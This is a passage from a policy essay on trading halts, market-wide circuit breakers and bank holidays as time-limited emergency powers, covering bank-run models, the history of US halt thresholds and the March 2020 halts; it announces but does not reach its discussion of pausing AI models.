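# Trading halts, circuit breakers and bank holidays as time-limited emergency powers, and what they suggest for pausing AI

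## What a time-limited pause does in a financial panic

A time-limited pause is a rule or order that stops a financial activity for a stated period and then lapses. The United States has four main kinds. A trading halt briefly stops trading in one security (a share, bond or similar tradable claim) or a whole market, and an exchange usually imposes it under its own rules. A market-wide circuit breaker halts all US stock trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. At the lowest threshold, a fall of 7 percent, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, according to the official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. In a trading suspension, the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), orders a stop to trading in a named security for up to ten days. A bank holiday is a government order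 that closes banks for a stated period, during which depositors cannot withdraw money.

Trading halts, circuit breakers and bank holidays all let somebody stop other people's transactions first and hear objections later, if at all. The usual defence is that the stop does some good quickly and is soon over. Before looking at any particular case, it therefore helps to understand what a pause can achieve in a panic and how the rules make it end.

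### Markets, banks and runs

A stock exchange is a marketplace where people trade company shares under common rules. A stock index is a number that tracks the combined price of a chosen group of shares. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now (*Futures Market Basics*, from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC, which regulates US futures markets). Moser (1990) describes stock index futures as contracts on a hypothetical basket of stocks, with one quoted price and settlement in cash, which makes them a convenient way for a large institution to adjust its exposure to the whole market.

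Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales gives the example of an investor who borrows a share, sells it at $60, buys a replacement at $40 and keeps the $20 difference, less costs. If the price instead rises to $80, the investor loses $20, and the possible loss is unlimited because a share price can keep rising. A trading halt prevents short sellers from buying shares back when they need to, just as it prevents owners from selling.

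A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends much of the money out for longer. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once because they expect the bank to fail. Whether the run is justified depends on whether the bank is illiquid or insolvent. An illiquid bank is short of cash. It owns assets worth more than it owes, but cannot sell them quickly without heavy losses. An insolvent bank owes more than its assets are worth, and time alone will not let it repay everybody.

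### Why stopping can help

In a steep fall, sellers may arrive much faster than buyers. People who would buy at the lower price may need an hour to notice it or find the money, and a halt gives them that time. This was part of the case for circuit breakers in the *Brady Report* (1988), which a presidential task force wrote after the stock market crash of October 1987. The task force wanted exchanges to use the halt to publicise how far sell orders outnumbered buy orders, to attract traders looking for bargains. It also wanted firms to have time to settle what they owed and check that everyone could pay, since doubts about who is solvent can spread a panic beyond the people who started it.

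Traders in a crash also lack information. A trader who sends an order to sell at whatever price the market offers does not know what that price will be, and it can fall a long way before the order goes through. Setting a minimum price removes that danger, but the trader must then choose the minimum without knowing what everyone else is about to do. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with this problem and found that a large enough wave of orders moves prices far from where fully informed traders would have put them. A well-designed halt may reduce the error by letting traders see the state of the market and revise their orders before trading resumes.

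A trading halt can help even if the price does not recover. The economist Laura Kodres notes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that the designers of circuit breakers did not expect a pause to reverse a fall, only perhaps to keep it from overshooting. She also puts some weight on giving trading systems time to process the backlog of orders. If people suspect that their orders are not going through fairly, mistrust adds to the panic.

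The Brady task force had a further argument, which I think is hard to dismiss.

A market under enough strain stops anyway, as order systems clog and dealers stop answering, so the choice is between a stop announced in advance and an unplanned one. A known rule may also change behaviour in calm times, because a fund that expects halts is less likely to assume it can sell everything in an afternoon.

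The argument is stronger for banks, because withdrawals can prompt more withdrawals. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard account of how this happens. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose a hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank puts the money into a project that pays $2 per dollar after two years, but returns only the original dollar if the bank pulls out after one. A quarter of the depositors will turn out to need their money after a year, and the bank promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws then.

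If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $30. The other $70 grows to $140, and the 75 who waited get about $1.87 each, so they were right to wait. But if all 100 withdraw after one year, the bank can raise only $100, which pays 83 people in full and leaves almost nothing for the rest. A depositor who doesn't need cash but expects the others to run does better by running too. Almost anything could create that expectation, including a run at another bank.

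Now suppose the bank announces that it will stop paying after the first 30 withdrawals. Those 30 take $36, the remaining $64 grows to $128, and the other 70 depositors get about $1.83 each. Anyone who can wait now does better by waiting, whatever the others do, so they have no reason to run. In general, if *t* is the share of depositors who need money early, *r* the early payment and *R* the full return, the cut-off can be anywhere from *t* to (*R* − *r*) / (*r*(*R* − 1)). In this example, that is between 25 and 66 of the 100 depositors. As long as the bank knows how many people need cash early, the announcement alone prevents the run, and the bank never has to refuse anyone who needs cash.

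This may not carry over to shares. The patient depositor in the model knows that waiting pays better, but a shareholder who waits through a halt may find a lower price when trading resumes. Expecting a halt could then make people sell sooner and bring the halt closer, a tendency known as the magnet effect.

The model also assumes that the bank's investments are sound, but the historical record suggests they often are not. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) conclude in *Bank Failures* that failures almost always go with poor fundamentals, whether or not a run took place. US examiners cited runs or a shortage of cash in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures, according to a summary of their reports in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. The Depression is a partial exception. Correia and colleagues also point to how little the failed banks' assets eventually fetched, which suggests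 that many were in trouble before the run. This evidence matters because examiners who arrive after a bank has sold its assets in a hurry might find it insolvent even if it was sound before the run.

They also find that strong banks usually survived runs, sometimes by suspending withdrawals and sometimes with new capital or help from other banks. So a pause can save a sound bank, but at an insolvent one it mostly postpones the losses. During a panic depositors cannot tell which banks are sound, and time to find out may be the most useful thing that closing the banks provides. Much then depends on how the authorities use that time. William Silber, in the New York Fed's *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009), credits the success of the March 1933 closure partly to an effective full guarantee of deposits at the banks that reopened.

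### What it costs

A pause stops people from selling or withdrawing when they most want to. In the banking example, depositors who can wait lose little when the bank stops paying, but if 40 people turn out to need cash early and the bank stops after paying 30, ten of them go without. Diamond and Dybvig show that no cut-off avoids this problem entirely when the number of such people is uncertain. They also cite the historians Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who reported that Americans who lived through such stoppages before deposit insurance thought them "anything but a satisfactory solution".

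In securities markets, a halt can also disable investors' hedges. An institution that holds shares and sells index futures against them relies on the two prices moving together, and Moser notes that circuit breakers disrupt this. More broadly, a halt keeps prices from reflecting what people know. Kodres reports that most theoretical work finds halts harmful compared with unimpeded trading, but that models with more realistic traders, some better informed than others, give results more favorable to halts. So the disagreement is largely about how well the market would have worked without the halt.

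These harms seem likely to grow with time in a way that the benefits do not. Buyers can learn of a price fall in minutes, and examiners can sort at least some banks in days, but each further day leaves more wages and rents unpaid. This is a good reason to limit the length of a pause, apart from any worry about abuse.

### Emergency powers and the seven parts of a pause

An emergency power is legal authority to respond immediately to an urgent danger, without first going through the notice, hearing or vote that the law normally requires. A measure with automatic expiry ends at a fixed time unless officials act to extend it, so people who want it to end only have to wait. An order and the power behind it can expire separately. For example, a ten-day order may end on schedule while the authority to issue another remains in law indefinitely.

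Seven parts are enough to describe any such pause. In an invented example, a small country has one stock exchange, and its markets commissioner may stop trading in a single company's shares.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that allows a pause to begin | The commissioner finds that a false report is moving the share price |
| Decision-maker | The person, body or formula that starts the pause | The commissioner, acting alone |
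| Scope | What the pause stops and what it leaves running | Trading in that company stops; all other trading continues |
| Time limit | The point at which a pause ends unless someone acts to continue it | The close of the third trading day |
| Renewal | Continuing a pause past its first time limit, on the same facts or on new ones | Once, for three more days, and only on a new finding |
| Restart | The procedure and conditions under which the stopped activity resumes | The company publishes a correction and the exchange holds an opening auction |
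| Review | A check on the pause by a court, a legislature or a hearing | A judge hears any objection within two days |

A rule can be strict in one part and loose in another. If the commissioner could renew a pause on the original finding as often as she liked, the three-day limit would constrain her very little. If the judge needed a month to hold a hearing, most pauses would end before it, leaving the time limit as the only real protection.

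A halt that is too narrow may just move the panic elsewhere, because traders who cannot sell in one market tend to move to another. For this reason, the *Brady Report* called for halts that cover stocks, options and stock-index futures together.

### The terms needed for AI

Governments have started to apply similar powers to artificial intelligence, and four terms help explain what they did. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data. Weights are the learned numbers in a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Running a model for users means keeping its weights on working computers and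 using them to answer requests.

A company can stop a service it runs, but it can't stop copies of an open-weight model, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as a model whose parameters anyone on the internet can download.

We start with the financial cases: circuit breakers, the SEC's suspensions, orders that closed the whole US market, the bank holiday of 1933 and closures abroad. We then cover the 18-day shutdown of two models made by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, and the bills that followed. For each pause, we ask whether it stayed narrow and ended when it was supposed to.

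## How market-wide circuit breakers are triggered and lifted

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. The *Brady Report* traced much of the selling to institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures automatically as prices fall. Other traders bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York, which spread the fall from one market to the other. The report therefore favored planned halts that covered both markets. It described the alternative as "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The phrase is quoted in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request after four halts in March 2020.

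The SEC approved the first market-wide rules exactly a year after the crash, on 19 October 1988, as a pilot. If the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, trading stopped for an hour. At 400 points it stopped for two hours.

### From points to percentages

When the rules began, 250 points was about 12 percent of the Dow and 400 points about 19 percent. Share prices then rose for years but the triggers didn't change, so by July 1996 the same falls amounted to only 4.5 and 7 percent, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the modern rules permanent. The exchanges first shortened the halts to 30 and 60 minutes, arguing that brokers' technology could now handle large order imbalances faster. In January 1997 they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, or roughly 5.4 and 8.5 percent. The SEC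 said it would work with the markets and the CFTC on procedures for reconsidering the triggers at least once a year.

The market hit the new triggers nine months after they took effect. At 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, the Dow was down 350 points, and trading stopped under the rules for the first time. Trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow fell another 200 points, and at 3:30 it reached the 550-point trigger. Because less than an hour of trading remained, the market closed for the day, with the Dow down 554 points, or 7.2 percent.

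Connault (2020), who studied the circuit breakers for the stock exchange IEX, quotes a later consensus that the halts were "needless at best". SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent, enough to set off the first halt, on 11 earlier days since 1945. They found little sign that the market had been running out of buyers, and thought trading should be halted only when a fall was so large that markets might otherwise close without coordination. Once trading resumed after the first halt, sellers knew that a further fall of only 200 points would close the market until morning. The MWCB Working Group reports a belief that this may have added to the selling.

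In April 1998, after a temporary measure that January, the exchanges switched the triggers from points to percentages. The new triggers were falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow. Each quarter, the exchanges converted these percentages into points using the Dow's average close in the previous month. The length of a halt depended on the time of day. A 10 percent fall before 2 p.m. stopped trading for an hour, one between 2:00 and 2:30 stopped it for half an hour, and a later one did not stop it at all.

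This rule failed in the opposite direction on 6 May 2010, during the flash crash. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the Dow dropped about 9 percent, and it rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded at one cent. No market-wide halt followed, because the fall stopped short of 10 percent. A slightly deeper fall would not have triggered one either, because the 10 percent halt applied only before 2:30 p.m. The only automatic pause was in the main S&P 500 futures contract, which a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted for five seconds.

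In 2012 the SEC approved the rules that still apply, again as a pilot. Most of the changes answered something that had gone wrong in 2010:

- The triggers came down to 7, 13 and 20 percent. The working group describes this as splitting the difference between the levels of 1997, which had proved too low, and those of 1998, which had proved too high.
- The S&P 500 replaced the Dow, because it covers many more companies and the most heavily traded index futures already follow it.
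- Exchanges now recalculate the triggers every day.
- Halts at the two lower triggers last 15 minutes and can start as late as 3:25 p.m.

The pilot ran for almost ten years, but the market did not reach the new triggers until March 2020, so for most of that time there were no halts to evaluate. The SEC made the rules permanent on 16 March 2022, two days before the pilot would have expired. The SEC had delayed the New York Stock Exchange's first application, partly because the exchange had not proposed to keep assessing whether the design suited the market. Under the final rules, the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt. They must also review the rules whenever the market falls more than 5 percent, which should make it harder for the triggers to become outdated unnoticed, as they did in the 1990s.

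### The rule as it now stands

Written as a procedure, the present rule has five steps.

1. Before the market opens, a computer takes the S&P 500's value at 4 p.m. on the previous trading day, *C*, and calculates three triggers: 0.93*C*, 0.87*C* and 0.80*C*.
2. From 9:30 a.m., when regular trading starts, the computer checks the index once a second.
3. If the index falls to 0.93*C* before 3:25 p.m., all US trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. This can happen only once a day.
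4. If the index falls to 0.87*C* before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for another 15 minutes, again only once a day.
5. If the index falls to 0.80*C* at any time in the trading day, trading ends until the next trading day.

Each threshold is a fall from the previous close, so a market that reopens after the first halt and falls another 7 percent does not necessarily halt again. The next halt comes only when the total fall reaches 13 percent, according to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). The 3:25 cut-off leaves time for shares to reopen before the close. A halt that began at 3:24 would end at 3:39, and the NYSE runs no reopening auctions after 3:50. Any share that has not reopened by then stays halted until the closing auction, which sets the day's official price.

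Securities information processors collect prices from every exchange and publish them in one stream. Their computers also monitor the index and trigger the halt, according to Cboe's *U.S. Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* (2025). Each exchange then stops trading in the shares it lists, and the other venues follow. In March 2020 this process halted trading in more than 9,000 securities.

A private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates the S&P 500 index used to trigger the circuit breakers, and the SEC does not regulate the index. The working group considered using the price of a traded product instead, such as a futures contract or a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but decided against it because one unusual burst of orders can move the price of a single product. In December 2020, for instance, the largest S&P 500 fund jumped from about $365 to $378 and back within a second. The group still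 worried that the index had no fully independent backup, and called the index a single point of failure. The company said it intended to have a separate firm calculate a second version.

### Reopening auctions

When a halt ends, each exchange reopens the shares it lists with an auction, which gathers the waiting buy and sell orders and executes as many as it can at one price.

During the halt, traders can add, change and cancel orders, but the exchange does not match them. Buy orders can therefore accumulate at higher prices than sell orders, which can't happen in normal trading. In Connault's example from 9 March 2020, the highest bid for QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq-listed companies, was $205 and the lowest offer was $187 just before the reopening auction. Buyers were willing to pay $193 or more for about 25,000 shares, and sellers were willing to sell about the same number at $193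 or less. Based on those orders alone, a price near $193 would satisfy both groups.

A halt lasts at least 15 minutes, and the rule sets no deadline for reopening any particular share. On the NYSE, firms called designated market makers oversee the reopening auctions and can run them by hand if necessary. On its sister exchange, NYSE Arca, the auctions are electronic. If the price would fall outside a set range, the system widens the range and tries again five minutes later. In March 2020, every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and every other security within 30 minutes.

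After a 20 percent fall, each exchange opens as usual the next morning. The exchanges agreed on this only in March 2020, after preparing for a joint rehearsal in 2019 and finding that they had planned to open in different ways.

### Coordination with futures, and rehearsals

In March 2020, shares and futures stopped trading almost together. CME, where the main S&P 500 futures trade, does not subscribe to the stock market's data feeds, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard a halt announced on a conference call. NYSE staff opened this call with the other exchanges and the regulators whenever a halt looked likely. Stopping futures trading took about a minute, and traders bought and sold some 4,400 contracts in that time. Those trades stood, but the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

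A mismatch in the rules caused more trouble before the stock market opened. CME did not let S&P 500 futures trade more than 5 percent below the previous close overnight. Futures hit this floor before three of the four halts, so traders could no longer use them to tell whether shares would open down 6 percent or 10. Funds that track the same index kept falling, and Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* reports gaps of more than 2 percent between the futures and the largest such fund. Optiver is a trading firm that profits from keeping these prices in line, so it has an interest in markets staying open, but the working group also wanted the floor lowered. CME lowered it to 7 percent below the close in October 2020. CME also began reopening futures ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before shares, to give traders a price to go by in the auctions.

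Optiver also proposed a larger change, which was to measure falls from the day's opening prices, with triggers of perhaps 4, 8 and 12 percent, and to have separate halts overnight. Its main example was 16 March 2020, when the market halted one second after opening and had to hold a second round of auctions 15 minutes later. An industry task force considered and rejected other ways to avoid such halts, including ignoring the first 15 minutes of trading. Its members noted that the opening minutes are often the most volatile and that bad news might one day break right at the opening. After the first early halt, several members had doubted the value of such halts, but they changed their minds as the halts became familiar. It is reasonable to want a familiar rule when people must follow it during a panic, but the same reasoning would support keeping almost any existing rule.

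Regular tests help maintain that familiarity. The processors were running four tests a year when the working group reported. The exchanges must now take part in every industry-wide test, and the larger firms they designate must join at least one a year. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced a test for the morning of Saturday 11 April 2026. Afterwards, each designated firm had to confirm that it could, or had tried to, receive the halt and resume messages and send orders in its usual way after a halt.

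### The halt of 9 March 2020

The S&P 500 closed at 2,972.37 on Friday 6 March 2020. The three triggers for Monday were therefore:

- 7 percent: 2,972.37 × 0.93 = 2,764.30
- 13 percent: 2,972.37 × 0.87 = 2,585.96
- 20 percent: 2,972.37 × 0.80 = 2,377.90

Over the weekend the news about COVID-19 worsened, and oil prices fell by as much as 30 percent after Saudi Arabia announced plans to pump more. Futures fell to the lowest price allowed in overnight trading. By about 9:10 on Monday morning, the largest S&P 500 fund was already trading more than 7 percent below its Friday close.

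Yet when the market opened at 9:30, the index showed a fall of only 3.6 percent. Connault attributes the difference to the index's use of each share's previous closing price until its first regular trade of the day. Nasdaq opens its shares electronically, and all of its companies in the index had traded within two seconds. The NYSE's opening auctions are partly manual, and only 200 of its 369 companies in the index had traded after three seconds. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. As those shares opened, the index fell towards its true level, and it crossed the halt threshold of 2,764.30 at 9:34:13. By Connault's estimate, an index that used current prices for every share would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01.

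Trading stopped for 15 minutes, and reopening auctions began at 9:49:13. The index recovered to 5.5 percent below Friday's close, fell again to 8.01 percent below it, and finished the day down 7.6 percent. The second fall through 2,764.30 didn't stop trading, because a halt at that level can happen only once a day and the next trigger was 178 points lower.

The market halted three more times in the following nine days. The MWCB Working Group gives these times and falls, with each fall measured from the previous close:

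| Date (2020) | Halt began | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

A 7 percent fall triggered all four halts. On 16 March the index came within one percentage point of triggering a second halt. The working group counted only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021 on which the S&P 500 fell 7 percent or more from the previous close, including the four in the table. The group concluded that the halts calmed the market, and the next section examines whether they did.

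### Price bands for single shares

The flash crash also led the exchanges to adopt a separate protection for individual shares, which the SEC approved on the same day in 2012. It blocks trades outside a price band around a share's recent average price. For example, if a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes and the band is 5 percent either way, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the listing exchange must pause trading in that share, normally for five minutes. The 15-second delay gives a momentary error time to correct itself, and the pause lets the price move further if the news justifies it. Unlike the market-wide rule, the bands restrict rises as well as falls.

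This design's weakness showed on the morning of 24 August 2015. Share prices fell sharply at the opening, though not far enough for a market-wide halt, and the bands triggered roughly 1,300 separate pauses, by the usual count. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, trading firms buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. But when trading in some of those shares has paused, the firms cannot price the basket properly or sell all of it, so they hold back. The fund's price then falls further and trading in it pauses too, sometimes repeatedly. Each pause may have been sensible for the individual security, but together they interfered with the trades that would have brought prices back into line.

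One response is to reopen more carefully, using auctions whose price range widens in steps, like those on NYSE Arca. In March 2020, the funds that reopened this way were less likely to pause again soon afterwards. Another is to stop the whole market once enough single shares have paused. The SEC raised this idea in 2012, but March 2020 did not test it, since no more than three S&P 500 companies had paused before any of the four market-wide halts. In the limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges that run the bands saw no need to recalibrate them for normal trading hours.

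Overnight trading is a harder case because there are fewer buyers and sellers. The major exchanges were due to begin it on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The processors' checks for a market-wide halt begin only at 9:30 a.m., so shares need other protection overnight. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) provides interim price bands of 20 percent between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., matching those private trading venues already used at night. A share that reaches the edge of its band is not paused automatically. The listing exchange may choose to halt it, and any halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session.

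### The rule in seven parts

During regular hours, the market-wide circuit breaker leaves almost nothing to judgement.

| Part | Market-wide circuit breaker |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close |
| Decision-maker | A formula, which the data processors apply to the index |
| Scope | All US trading in shares and share options, with index futures halting alongside; traders can still enter and cancel orders |
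| Time limit | 15 minutes at 7 and 13 percent; the rest of the trading day at 20 percent |
| Renewal | None at the same level; only a deeper fall can start another halt that day |
| Restart | An auction in each share, or a normal opening the next day after a 20 percent fall |
| Review | No hearing for the traders it stops; the exchanges send the SEC an analysis within six months |

The halt begins automatically, without an official judging whether the fall is a panic or a sensible response to bad news. Staff on the exchanges' conference call learn that it has begun but don't have to approve it. This makes the halt quick and predictable, and companies and politicians have no one to lobby on the day.

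The exchanges and the SEC use their discretion earlier, when they set the thresholds, and their record is mixed. They let a 12 percent trigger shrink to 4.5 percent as the market rose. After one needless closure they replaced it with a trigger that proved too high, and then they settled on 7 percent. The working group conceded that nobody can set such levels with "surgical precision". But the exchanges and the SEC could make each correction between crises, in published rules, with years of market data to draw on.

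## Whether circuit breakers calm a falling market

Soon after each halt in March 2020, US share prices moved less from one second to the next. The exchanges' working group took this as a sign that the halts had worked. But a circuit breaker stops trading near the worst point of a fall, after which trading often becomes calmer even without a halt. It is hard to know how prices would have moved if trading had continued, or whether the prospect of a halt had already made the fall steeper.

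### The theory on each side

The usual argument for halts is that they give buyers and information time to arrive, and Greenwald and Stein's model supports it. The economist Lucy Ackert reviewed later work in *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, written for the UK Government Office for Science. One model she reviewed, by Kodres and O'Brien (1994), suggests that limits on price moves help traders share risk when a shock arrives before they can make the trades they want.

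Another argument is that some crashes are like bank runs. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, note that failures of coordination can start a downward spiral in share prices, much as they can cause a run on a bank. If investors sell only because they expect others to, a halt may break the spiral, but it also prevents people who need the money from selling. In an earlier model by Draus and Van Achter (2015), halts therefore do the most good when few traders are likely to need cash urgently.

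Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the main objection to circuit breakers in 1994. If investors who have to sell that day think the market may close, they sell immediately instead of spreading their orders over the afternoon. More sales then reach the market while there are few buyers, so the price falls faster and a closure becomes more likely, which is known as the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam suggested that exchanges could weaken this effect by making the timing of halts partly random, but buyers may stay away if they don't know when trading will stop or resume.

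### How an expected closure moves prices

In Subrahmanyam's model, investors have to trade for reasons the model doesn't explain. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that a magnet effect can also arise among investors who choose freely when to trade. Its model has one stock, one trading day and two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could with their own money. If the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day.

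While the market is open, the share price lies between the optimists' and the pessimists' valuations, closer to that of the richer group. Investors who borrow to buy shares rely on being able to sell if the price drops. They cannot sell while the market is closed, and a large enough fall in the shares' value could leave them owing more than they own. So when the market closes, the optimists will hold only the shares they can buy with their own money. The pessimists must hold the rest, and they will put all their money into shares only if the price falls to their own valuation. The pessimists therefore set the closing price, however little of the market's wealth they own.

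The optimists know this in advance, so as the price approaches the threshold, they borrow less and hold fewer shares than they otherwise would. The price therefore falls further on the same bad news, even before any halt.

In a simplified, invented example, optimists value a share at $100, pessimists value it at $98, and optimists own 60 percent of the wealth. The price is the wealth-weighted average, $99.20, so a 5 percent circuit breaker would close the market at $94.24. Bad news then lowers both valuations by 3.84 percent, to $96.16 and $94.24. Without a circuit breaker, the price would fall 3.84 percent to $95.39 and trading would continue. With one, the price can drop 5 percent to the pessimists' $94.24, which closes the market. If optimists owned 90 percent of the wealth, a 3.3 percent drop in both valuations would be enough to close it, because the price would start further above the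 pessimists' valuation.

In the full model, wealth also shifts between the groups during the day, and their disagreement matters less toward the end of the day. Chen and colleagues assumed a daily volatility (the typical size of price moves) of 3 percent and a circuit breaker at 5 percent. A quarter of the way through the day, the circuit breaker lowers the price by up to 1.2 percent. Volatility at the threshold reaches 6 percent, compared with a little over 3 percent without a circuit breaker. Three quarters of the way through, the price effect is no more than 0.3 percent and volatility peaks at 4.5 percent.

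Higher volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold in the next few minutes, which is the magnet effect. Regulators who choose a threshold by counting past falls will therefore underestimate how often it will stop the market, because those falls happened without a circuit breaker. In the model, a circuit breaker does reduce the number of days on which the high and low are more than 6.5 percent apart, but it increases the number with a gap of 4.5 to 6.5 percent.

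Unlike the model, the American rule stops trading for only 15 minutes at its two lower thresholds, so an investor with borrowed money runs much less risk of being trapped. A daily volatility of 3 percent also means a market is in serious trouble. By comparison, the S&P 500 moved an average of 0.7 percent a day in the first three weeks of February 2020.

The results are also sensitive to the assumptions. In the main calculation, optimists hold 90 percent of the wealth, and there is no limit on how far the share's value can fall while the market is closed. When Chen and colleagues limited the possible fall but kept the optimists at 90 percent, the result reversed, and the circuit breaker raised prices and lowered volatility. With the optimists at 30 or 60 percent, the original result held. The 2017 model also leaves out the poor information and uncertain order prices that halts are supposed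 to help with, so it mainly measures the drawbacks of halts. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a circuit breaker can make investors as a whole better or worse off.

### The evidence from March 2020

Researchers cannot observe how the market would have moved on 9 March 2020 without the halt, so they have to compare that day with others. The MWCB Working Group compared the four halt days with January 2020 and with the other days between 24 February and 1 May. It mainly measured how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved each second. These movements were unusually large before the halts and shrank soon after trading resumed. The combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions on each halt day roughly matched the volume of normal openings in January, so buyers and sellers had not abandoned the market.

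The group concluded that volatility after the halts was near its January level, but its detailed analysis supports this only for exchange-traded funds and similar products. For other shares, volatility settled at the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts.

Comparing the market before and after each halt is also weak evidence that the halts caused the calm. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, when prices often move most, so some calming was likely anyway. On 16 March, only one second of trading preceded the halt. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced a lending facility on the 17th, which makes the days harder to compare.

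The group's members and advisers had good data and knew how the halts worked in practice, but they also had reason to find that the rule had succeeded. The members came from the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, which were judging their own rule. The advisers came from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four trading firms.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, had a similar interest. Its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that after the halts returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Its researchers compared shares at the bottom of the S&P 500 with others just outside it and found no significant difference. This suggests that index membership did not matter, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the halts, because they stopped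 trading in both groups. Less favourably, firms became more reluctant to offer trades after market-wide halts than after halts in single shares.

Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change after an event with the change in a group that the event did not affect. They found that the halts increased volatility and widened the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, just after trading reopened. The halts also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilise the market.

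The extra purchases fit the argument for halts, since buyers who had time to look for bargains seem to have found some. But a market-wide halt stops trading in all American shares, so any comparison group must come from another time or another market, where conditions were different. An abstract from the World Federation of Exchanges also reports that trading costs fell after the halts, whereas Li and Yao found wider spreads, which make trading more expensive. The difference may come from the shares or the minutes they studied, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on either result.

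### Whether traders rushed to sell

The working group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. It noted that after each halt the index fell past the 7 percent threshold and stopped falling at a different level, between 8 and 12.2 percent down. This is a poor test of the 7 percent threshold, because the magnet effect concerns trading before a halt. On 16 March, however, the index turned back less than a percentage point from the 13 percent threshold, which is some evidence against a magnet effect there. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, because the market has never come close to it under the present rule. In theory the effect should be strongest at that threshold, because reaching it closes the market for the day.

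Chen and colleagues found signs of the effect in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached a threshold, trading volume rose, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose faster the closer the market came. This fits the model, but bad news could produce a similar pattern without a circuit breaker. Before the working group's report, the S&P 500 had fallen 6 percent or more during the day only five times under the present rule, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. The evidence from just above the threshold therefore comes almost entirely from one crisis.

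The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive orders just before the American halts, which doesn't look like a rush to sell. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices moved faster as they approached the limit, but in most cases trading volume fell. Buyers may have withdrawn before the halt, so that even modest selling moved prices a long way, much as a rush to sell would have.

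Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the March 2020 halts and thought the market would probably have managed without them. Chen would rather have regulators watch for disorderly trading than rely on the size of a price fall. This might avoid some needless halts, but someone would have to decide within minutes whether trading was disorderly, a judgment the present formula doesn't require.

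### Single shares and laboratory markets

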